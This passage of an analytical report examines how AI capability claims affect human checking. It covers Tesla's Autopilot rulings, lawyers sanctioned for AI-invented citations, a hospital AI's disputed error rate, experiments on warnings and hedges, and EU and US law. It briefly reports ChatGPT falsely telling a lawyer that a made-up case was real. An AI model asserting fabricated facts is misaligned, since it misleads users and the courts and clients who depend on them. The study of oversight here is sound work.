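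After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV accepted that Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly, in violation of state law. However, it reduced the penalty by permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the sales suspension.

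The decision establishes that Tesla made misleading capability claims, but it does not show that drivers watched the road less. The DMV compared Tesla's claims with what its cars could do, and did not need to measure drivers' attention to reach its conclusion. The department's statement that false claims about vehicles "endanger lives" is plausible, given the driving experiments, but it is not a finding about how Tesla's customers drove.

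Tesla's change of marketing could help answer that question. Its cars record warnings for inattention, so researchers with access to those records could compare people who bought the same model shortly before and after the change. Buyers in any states where Tesla kept the old name would make a useful comparison group, though years of publicity about Autopilot could hide part of the effect.

Another California case shows how hard it is to prove that people even saw a claim. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed some buyers to sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. The judge reasoned that Tesla sells directly to customers rather than through independent dealers, so people considering an expensive driving package were very likely to visit its website (*class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). Tesla argued on appeal that nothing proved every buyer had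 seen the disputed statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

In October 2026, the appeals court ruled that the buyers could not sue as a class (Ehsan, 2026, *Tesla Just Won in Court*). The court did not decide whether Tesla's claims were true.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Lawyers who submit AI-invented cases often have to explain to a judge why they did not look them up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision by a federal court in New York, Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, had used it to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. He said he had thought it was a kind of super search engine and had not realised that it could make up cases. When he questioned one of the cases, he asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and it said that it was.

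The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm, largely because they had stood by the cases after others could not find them. Schwartz seems to have skipped a check because he mistook ChatGPT for a search engine, which would not normally invent the documents it lists. But he did not attribute that belief to a promise from OpenAI, and a more accurate benchmark score would not have corrected it.

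Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, made a similar mistake in a case decided in 2024. He found cases with Google Bard, which he took to be a supercharged search engine, and sent them to his own lawyer, who filed them without checking because he thought they came from another attorney. The judge declined to punish either man. No capability claim could have caused the lawyer's failure to check, because he did not know an AI was involved.

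Lawyers have also filed false citations after using products sold for legal research. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline. A second firm used the outline in a brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. A court-appointed special master ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Magesh and colleagues had already found high error rates in legal research tools on difficult questions, so a vendor's reassurance could have contributed to a mistake like this one. But the penalty was based on what the lawyers failed to do, not on what any vendor had told them. The second firm's lawyers did not know that AI had helped write the outline, so they resembled Cohen's lawyer more than Schwartz.

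A stronger case would include evidence that the lawyer read the vendor's claim and checked less afterwards. Courts have little reason to collect that evidence, because lawyers are responsible for their citations whatever a vendor promised.

### A hospital AI's stated error rate

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated the rate accurately.

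A hospital could not interpret that figure without knowing which errors Pieces counted as severe and what denominator it used. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day, each with 20 statements, should expect a severe error about every 100 days if the rate is one per 100,000 summaries, but about every five days if it is one per 100,000 statements. Neither figure covers errors that fall just short of severe, which a nurse may still need to catch.

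Hospitals would also struggle to test the claim. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors, even if its checks never missed one. Customers therefore depend heavily on the developer's method when a claim is this strong.

The settlement addressed that problem by requiring Pieces, if it advertises such measurements, to explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or to have an independent auditor support its claims. Pieces also agreed to tell customers about the product's limits and known harmful uses. It paid no penalty. The settlement did not establish that the figure was false, that doctors and nurses knew of it, or that they read summaries less carefully because of it.

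### Which cases reach court

Court cases are a poor guide to how often capability claims weaken oversight, because they arise only after a failure. A driver who believes an exaggerated claim but watches the road anyway does not appear in court records. Suppose half of drivers have seen a misleading advertisement that has no effect on them. About half the drivers who crash will still have seen it, and a lawyer could present each of those crashes as evidence against the advertisement. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare drivers who crashed with similar drivers who did not.

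Few of the failures that reach court end in a verdict. Tesla had settled many similar lawsuits or had them dismissed, but it refused an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla has continued to settle others. In one case, the driver had hit a concrete barrier while playing a game on his phone. The case settled just before trial, so no jury decided what he had believed about Autopilot.

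The rules on fault narrow the set of cases further. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would have collected nothing. Bystanders have a better chance of collecting damages, so the cases most likely to produce large awards are not typical of Autopilot crashes.

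People in court also have reasons to emphasise some causes over others. Injured people gain by blaming a wealthy company's marketing, while Tesla gains by blaming the driver. A lawyer facing punishment for invented citations benefits from appearing sincerely mistaken about a new tool rather than careless. These accounts may be true, but people can easily claim to have held a mistaken belief, and such claims are hard to disprove.

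What people did or said before a lawsuit is more reliable than their later testimony. McGee said in his emergency call that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He told the police he had been using "cruise control", a modest term for a system he later said he had trusted to avoid crashes. He was in shock and may have been speaking loosely, so this doesn't prove that his later testimony was wrong. The record of his 23 strikeouts is stronger evidence of how he supervised the car, because it doesn't depend on his memory or on what he stood to gain.

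## Whether warnings and documentation restore checking

A developer accused of exaggerating what its product can do may reply that the product also carries warnings. ChatGPT, for example, displays a notice that it can make mistakes. George McGee ignored his Tesla's warnings for months, but his case alone doesn't show how people usually respond to warnings.

A warning might make people more suspicious of every answer, or it might help them tell wrong answers from right ones. People who are merely more suspicious catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. A trial that counts only the errors people accept can therefore overstate the warning's benefit.

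### General warnings

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects. They had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The study showed good and bad advice about equally often.

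One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information". A third saw highlighting on words the model had been less certain of. The fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out the answer themselves.

| Advice on the logic questions | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
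|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 63% |

These figures cover cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. With highlighting or implied answers, people rejected significantly more bad advice, but they also seemed to accept less good advice, although those drops were not statistically significant. To measure the balance between the two, Bo and colleagues divided the acceptance rate for good advice by the rate for bad advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio (1.62 against 1.17, p = 0.04).

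This is weak support for disclaimers. Across both tasks, the researchers compared that ratio with the unchanged advice twelve times, and this was the only significant result. None of the three changes significantly affected the accuracy of participants' final answers. Participants also couldn't follow the disclaimer, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources.

When so much of the advice shown is bad, anything that makes people reject more advice looks helpful. Suppose instead that the AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, and people still respond at the rates in the table. Highlighting would lead them to reject about two more wrong answers and 13 more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

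ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect in a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. In each of three cases, 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it.

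The title overstates the result. The trial's margin of error is wide enough that the notice could have cut the rate of changed diagnoses to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. Both groups followed little of the advice, so a warning could not have reduced reliance by much. The researchers had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so switching from one to the other was not clearly a mistake.

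Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. This is to be expected, because "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is true whether a system is wrong 1% or 30% of the time. In the earlier $200 example, a user who believes the developer's claimed error rate of 2% already accepts that the tool makes mistakes, so the warning gives them no reason to start checking.

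Repetition probably weakens warnings further. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times, but someone who uses a chatbot at work may see one thousands of times.

### Uncertainty in the answer itself

A system can also express doubt in its answers, where users are more likely to notice it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. In two of those groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, phrased in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

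| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Said they searched the internet themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weaker than the difference in significance suggests.

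Access to the AI affected checking much more than the hedges did. People with access searched far less, took longer over each question and got fewer right than people without it. First-person hedges restored most of the lost accuracy but little of the lost searching. People in the first-person hedge group did search more often when an answer carried a hedge (34% of the time, against 23% when it didn't), so hedged wording can prompt people to check.

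The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Participants in the first-person group were almost equally accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). The hedges may have made people more careful with all the answers. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers could help more, but Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models' own expressions of doubt are poor indicators of their accuracy.

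The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and people did better without them, so relying on the AI less was likely to help. With a current system that knows more than its users, the same hedges might make people reject good answers.

People were also less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A developer that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to choose impersonal hedges, which may do less for accuracy.

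A newer survey suggests that tone matters less. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short medical conversations with a chatbot. People generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they said they would seek a second opinion. However, the conversations with disclaimers also differed in other ways, and people reported only what they would do, so Kim and colleagues' older experiment is still better evidence about wording.

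### Explanations and sources

Many chatbots now explain their answers and link to sources, which should make checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with an AI that was right on half of them. They could open any links the AI gave but not search for themselves.

| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
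|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, including its wrong ones. Sources helped people whether the AI was right or wrong. Among people given sources, those who also saw an explanation did 6.5 points better when the AI was right and 8.7 points worse when it was wrong. At those rates, leaving out explanations would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time. For a product that is usually right, explanations would therefore raise overall accuracy while leading people to accept more of its errors.

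People rarely used the sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The sources were mostly accurate and relevant, but when the AI was wrong, people who opened one still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. They had chosen to check, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their accuracy.

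Three of the AI's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations that put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. With only three contradictory explanations, the gap may partly reflect differences between the questions. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their remaining errors may be harder to spot.

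In a study by Irons and colleagues, participants also missed more errors when they saw AI-written explanations. The researchers report preliminary evidence that the problem was worse for complex answers, and they suggest giving people the full document in those cases.

### Making people think first

Some designs, such as Bo and colleagues' implied answers, make people work before they can accept an answer. In the jar task, the advice left out the last step of the calculation, so participants had to finish the arithmetic to learn the AI's estimate.

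Many people seem not to have made the effort. If any move toward the AI's estimate counts as reliance, people resisted bad advice 43% of the time, up from 15%, but followed good advice 67% of the time, down from 91%. Relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it unchanged. The disclaimer added little time. All three changes made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

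Another option is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Everyone in both Bo and colleagues' trial and the medical student trial did this, so neither trial can show whether it helps. Bo and colleagues suggest that it may itself reduce overreliance, in which case their other measures had less overreliance to correct.

Answering before considering the advice takes a lot of time. On the logic questions, people spent longer on their own answer than on considering the advice. Some of that time went on reading the question, which anyone checking the advice would need to do anyway. But a lawyer who uses an AI to avoid writing a first draft would lose most of the benefit if they had to write one.

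Answering before seeing the AI's advice is also a poor check when people are usually wrong. On their own, participants got 36% of the logic questions right, and after reading the advice they got 46%. They would have reached 62% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Answering first lets people compare the two answers, but they still need a way to tell which is better.

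A manager also cannot rely on reviewers to report when they are unsure. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one.

### Telling users where an AI fails

A specific warning can be far more useful than a general one. Suppose 90 of a legal tool's 100 answers concern contract dates, where it is wrong 1% of the time, and ten concern foreign case law, where it is wrong 30% of the time. Using the earlier figures of $200 for a missed error and $5 for a check that catches 80% of errors, the expected costs are:

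- $780 if the user checks nothing
- $656 if the user checks everything
- $350 if the user checks only the foreign case law

A user who knows only that the tool "can make mistakes" cannot choose the cheapest option.

Whether people act on such information is less certain. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to identify fake hotel reviews, types of terrain in satellite images, or species of bird. Some worked alone, and some had help from a simulated AI, which the researchers described as 90% accurate. Others had the same AI plus descriptions of its record on the types of items where it performed worst. For example, a review with more than three exclamation marks came with a note that the model was 20% accurate on such reviews.

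On the review and bird tasks, people who saw the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone. But they were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without descriptions. Each of the three tasks had two groups of items on which the AI did badly, and the descriptions clearly helped with only one of these six groups, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People who had the AI without descriptions did worse on this pair than people working alone, and adding the descriptions undid that harm.

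Blanchard and colleagues overstate these results in their review by saying that the descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance across all three tasks. But the experiment had about 25 people in each group and could reliably detect only large differences, so a modest benefit is still possible.

People can fail to use even precise information, as happened with the fake reviews. With only two possible labels, anyone who always reversed the AI's verdict on the reviews where it was 20% accurate would have been right 80% of the time. But people who saw the descriptions did not do significantly better on those reviews than people who did not see them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI. They may have needed practice, since their accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points over the 30 reviews.

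Participants in this experiment could only accept or override the AI. A warning that it confuses two woodpecker species helps someone who can tell them apart. At work, a person who cannot judge an answer can often look it up, so specific warnings may help more there than in the experiment. The warnings also had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or wanted to use it again, so they may put users off less than hedging does.

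Of these trials, this experiment comes closest to testing a system card, but its descriptions were much easier to use because they were one sentence long and appeared beside the items they concerned. A system card's reader has to open it, find the relevant failure and remember it while working. Kim and colleagues put expressions of uncertainty in the AI's answers partly because users might overlook them in introductory material. If 61% of people never open a source linked below an answer, few are likely to consult a long technical document before using a chatbot.

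System cards could still improve checking indirectly. A law firm's technology team might read one and require a second person to review the model's output on tasks it does badly. The lawyers would then check more even if none of them had seen the card. A survey of how many users read system cards would not measure this effect.

### How often chatbots still give medical warnings

Warnings can help only if they appear, and in medical answers they have become rare among the models tested by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025). For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, they put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not qualified to give medical advice, fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

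The disclaimer rate for questions about medical images also reportedly fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% figure does not match the reported results for individual models. One 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave a disclaimer for 69% of chest X-rays. Averaging the four 2025 models' results gives about 10%, so the rate still fell, but by less.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which chatbots still give often. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in July 2025 on questions from real patients with undiagnosed symptoms. Although the models had mostly stopped saying "I'm not a doctor", 97% of their 908 answers said that the patient should consult a professional.

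Advice to see a professional may be the more useful message, because it tells the patient how to check the answer. But when nearly every answer includes it, patients learn little about which answers most need checking. GPT-4o usually told people to see a professional even when their symptoms were suitable for self-care. All four models used more urgent language for more urgent cases, though, so patients could still learn something from the advice.

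Warnings may also be missing where people need them most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on lower back pain in November 2025. The models did well on written questions and badly on medical scans, yet they gave a disclaimer or similar caution in 83% of answers to written questions and only 28% of answers about scans. The researchers used just five scan cases, chosen to be difficult, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

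Sharma's and Reis's teams tested the models through developer APIs, so their counts leave out any standing notice that people using the same models in a chat app might also see.

### Warnings and claims together

A developer may defend a strong claim by saying that it also warned users, but that defense depends on how people respond when they see both. None of these trials varied both the warning and the claim. The closest is *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a student's survey in which 52 people read short passages of advice. Some passages had no disclaimer, and the others had one in varying positions and styles. Half of the passages included persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend". Neither the disclaimer's placement nor the persuasive phrases had a clear effect.

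The survey provides little evidence about capability claims, because the phrases promoted the advice rather than an AI's accuracy. Its measure of influence also seems unreliable, since people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 given by people who saw one in a banner at the top.

The other experiments changed either the warning or the claim, or shifted the emphasis between capabilities and limits.

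| What the researchers changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | AI advice | Better balance of reliance on logic questions but not on jars |
| ChatGPT's notice (Kıyak and colleagues) | Feedback attributed to ChatGPT | No detectable effect |
| Descriptions of specific failures (Cabrera and colleagues) | Claim that the AI was 90% accurate | Clear benefit over the AI alone in one of six groups of hard items |
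| Stated accuracy (Yin and colleagues) | AI predictions | More switching to the AI's answer at 90% or 95% than at 60% or 70% |
| Emphasis on capabilities or limits (Singer and Jenness) | Car and safety facts | More confidence that the car would avoid a crash when the material stressed capabilities |

These results do not show which change would improve checking most, because the tasks and measures differ. In principle, changing the claim has an advantage over adding a warning, because users can judge from an accurate error rate whether checking is worthwhile. After a general warning, they may still believe an exaggerated figure. A specific warning can correct that figure for the tasks it names, but users may still apply the exaggerated one to other tasks.

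Cabrera and colleagues come closest to testing whether a specific warning can counter an exaggerated claim. Everyone who used their AI saw an accuracy figure of 90%, but it was right on only 73% of the items. Because no one saw an accurate figure, the experiment cannot show whether the warning would have worked better alongside one.

Accurate warnings may not cancel the effect of a flattering presentation. The best evidence is still Singer and Jenness's study of drivers, in which two groups received identical safety facts but had different expectations.

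## What AI developers owe the people who check their systems

When a reviewer believes an exaggerated claim and misses an AI's error, the developer, the reviewer and the reviewer's employer could each have prevented the resulting loss. People disagree about who should have prevented it. Some think developers must not make claims that undermine the human checks they rely on. Others hold the people and organisations that use the system responsible. A third group thinks the wording of claims matters little and developers should build checks into the product.

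### Developers who count on human checking

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a person has to review the system's output, the argument's strength depends partly on what that reviewer believes about the system. On this view, advertisements belong in the safety case because they can change what the reviewer believes.

Suppose a tool makes errors in 6% of its outputs and a check catches 80% of them. If reviewers check every output, 1.2% of outputs reach clients with an error. If a developer's capability claim leads reviewers to skip half their checks, that rate rises to 3.6%. The developer has then tripled the number of errors that reach clients without changing the model, and a safety case that still assumes 1.2% is wrong.

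There is little direct evidence that developers' capability claims make people check text less. But a developer who assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors needs evidence for that figure too. The obvious way to get it is to test reviewers who have seen the marketing.

The objection that developers control only a small part of what people hear about AI is harder to answer. In several experiments, participants expected a capable system before they read anything about it. A company that describes its model modestly may not make its users much more careful, and may lose customers to a rival that boasts. This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer.

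Developers owe reviewers an accurate understanding of how good a product is, even if reviewers then check less. Needless checks cost money too, so developers have no duty to understate the product's quality to keep reviewers nervous.

### Professionals and deployers

The best argument for making users responsible for checking a model's output is that they know the task. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot tell whether a summary will go into a school newsletter or a patient's record, but a hospital using the model knows, and it can decide who reads the summary and how much time they have. Professionals also charge for their judgment. Judges have punished lawyers for filing invented cases regardless of what a vendor had promised, and if lawyers could pass the blame to the vendor, they would have less reason to read the cases they cite.

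Under EU law, deployers share responsibility for oversight. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. CEE Legal Matters sets out the argument that most of the responsibility should move to deployers, because general-purpose systems have no specific intended use. It adds that regulators might disagree if a developer's acceptable-use policy covers a high-risk application, because the developer would then have acknowledged that use.

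Developers usually know more about their systems' errors than deployers do, even though deployers know more about the task. A hospital would have had to check about 300,000 outputs to test the error rate that Pieces advertised. Users learn from experience only if they check, and people who believe an exaggerated claim have less reason to check. The warnings they receive are mostly general, and general warnings did little in trials. The client or patient harmed by an error may have seen neither the claim nor the warning.

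A lawyer's duty to read the cases does not remove a vendor's duty to tell the truth about its tool. Putting the main duty on users makes the most sense for a large organisation that can run its own tests, and the least for someone at home asking a chatbot about a rash.

The EU has relaxed one of the duties this view depends on. The AI Act originally required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy. According to its preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. Developers therefore have less reason to assume that the people checking their systems are well trained.

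### Checks built into the product

The experiments give some support to the view that wording matters little. In Yin's first study, stated accuracy had only a small effect once people had seen the model's score. In the trial by Kim and colleagues, people searched less when they had an AI, and hedged wording reversed little of that drop. Design can do more than wording. In the study by Irons and colleagues, showing people the relevant source passages made checking faster with little loss of accuracy. Those passages also help users who have never read the launch announcement.

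The European Commission's *Article 14* lets developers meet the AI Act's oversight requirement by building measures into the system, identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera feed. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

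People can bypass a built-in check if they think it is pointless. Claude Code users often switched permission checks off. Some of that was surely sensible, but someone who has read that an agent almost never errs will see a confirmation button mainly as a delay. Built-in checks can also become capability claims. A lawyer who sees a label such as "citations verified" could skip reading the cases, just as one who sees a promise about links could.

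Better design will probably help more than better wording with errors that a reviewer could catch if the right passage were on screen. Developers still need to publish honest error rates, because deployers use them to decide which outputs a second person should check. A product that forces a check on everything wastes effort on the tasks it does well and leads people to click through without checking.

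### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main rules on accuracy and oversight cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or those that perform a safety function in certain regulated products. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that puts it on the market, usually the developer.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the level of accuracy deployers can expect, the metric used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also describe the oversight measures. *Article 15* repeats the requirement to declare accuracy levels and metrics.

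Neither article requires an error rate for each task or prescribes a metric. If a developer's system performed like the best one in the study by Das and colleagues, the developer could declare that 98.5% of its statements have support, name the metric and argue that it had complied, even though one answer in five contained a problem. A regulator could reply that the instructions were incomplete. The European Commission's *Recital 74* urges providers to avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements", which would support the regulator's argument, but recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not create duties of their own.

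The earlier example of a legal tool that is weak on foreign case law would be easier to deal with. Foreign case law is a known circumstance that affects the tool's accuracy, so Article 13 should require the developer to disclose it.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits and to disregard or override its output. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

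Awareness may not be enough. Almost all the drivers in the Maryland experiment knew they had to supervise the car, yet those who had the AutonoDrive training still expected too much of it. Regulators will also struggle to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to set clear standards for how well overseers must recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits.

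The Act also gives marketing a legal role, because the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose partly by its "promotional or sales materials and statements". A company that advertises a general chatbot for screening job applicants could therefore bring it under the high-risk rules, even if the manual never mentions hiring. Since the intended purpose determines which risks the oversight has to address, this gives some legal support to the idea that claims belong in the safety case.

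None of these duties applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

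Many of the products in the studies and court cases will stay outside these rules even then. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that does the same for law firms, and it doesn't include ordinary coding agents. Since August 2025, a separate rule has required developers of general-purpose models to document capabilities and limitations for companies that build on their models, but that information may never reach the person checking an answer.

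### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers more products and takes effect sooner. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). (The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the uncorrected date, 9 December.) Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but by about August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so.

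A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires courts to consider the product's presentation when deciding this. A developer that describes its medical assistant as nearly error-free may therefore raise the standard the assistant has to meet.

The test is what the public at large may expect, not what the injured person believed. That removes much of the difficulty in cases like George McGee's, where nobody could establish which of Tesla's statements he had seen. An injured patient would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that a nurse had read the advertisement.

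Under the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The preamble also treats some misuse as foreseeable, including misuse by a machine operator who loses concentration. A lawyer for the patient could argue by analogy that a developer should expect a tired nurse to skim the fiftieth summary of a shift.

Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, courts will also be able to order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include internal tests showing how often the system failed on a particular task. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A developer would be taking a serious risk if it advertised an error rate different from the one it had measured.

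However, the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient injured because of a false summary could have a claim, but a law firm that paid a penalty for invented citations would need to use a contract claim or another law instead to recover the money.

### The Workado case and American policy

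The best US example of action against an AI accuracy claim is the Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing, and that Workado had trained or fine-tuned its model to classify only academic writing effectively.

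An editor who ran 100 blog posts through the detector would have expected about two mistakes and got about 47. The editor would also have struggled to find them, because nobody can establish who wrote a blog post by rereading it, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation. Users who cannot check an output have to rely mostly on the accuracy claim. Workado might have been able to defend its claim if it had limited the figure to academic text.

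Workado settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The final order allows it to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. According to the FTC, Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports over four years. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably involve information about how a company trained and tested its model.

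American policy on AI then became more permissive. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools. This was its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) explains that the order had banned Rytr from offering a service that probably helped people write false reviews. The FTC decided it could not condemn a tool merely because someone might misuse it.

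The Rytr decision does little to protect a company that publishes a false accuracy figure. That case concerned what customers might do with a tool, whereas Workado's concerned what the company had told its customers. Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, likewise sees the shift mainly in cases where a product has both lawful and unlawful uses. The timing also supports this reading, since the commission approved the Workado order by three votes to none on 28 August 2025 (MLex, *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado*, 2025), the month after the Action Plan appeared.

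Still, developers may now expect fewer cases over claims less blatant than Workado's. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned that past settlements had become less reliable as precedents and noted that a December 2025 executive order required the FTC to issue a policy statement on AI. States can also act on their own, as California did against Tesla and Texas against Pieces.

### Factual claims and sales talk

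Advertising law treats a factual claim differently from sales talk, which American lawyers call puffery. A factual claim is one that evidence could disprove, and the advertiser needs a reasonable basis before making it. Puffery is praise so vague or so obviously exaggerated that reasonable customers wouldn't take it as fact. The last column below applies that test to some statements by AI companies and does not report court rulings.

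| Statement | How someone could show it to be false | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| "98 percent" accurate | Test the product on text of known origin | Factual claim |
| Hallucinations cut "to nearly zero" | Count them in a sample of answers | Factual claim, despite having no number |
| "Fiduciary-Grade AI" | No agreed test, but buyers may infer a high standard of care | Unclear |
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | No agreed definition of AGI | Sales talk or opinion |

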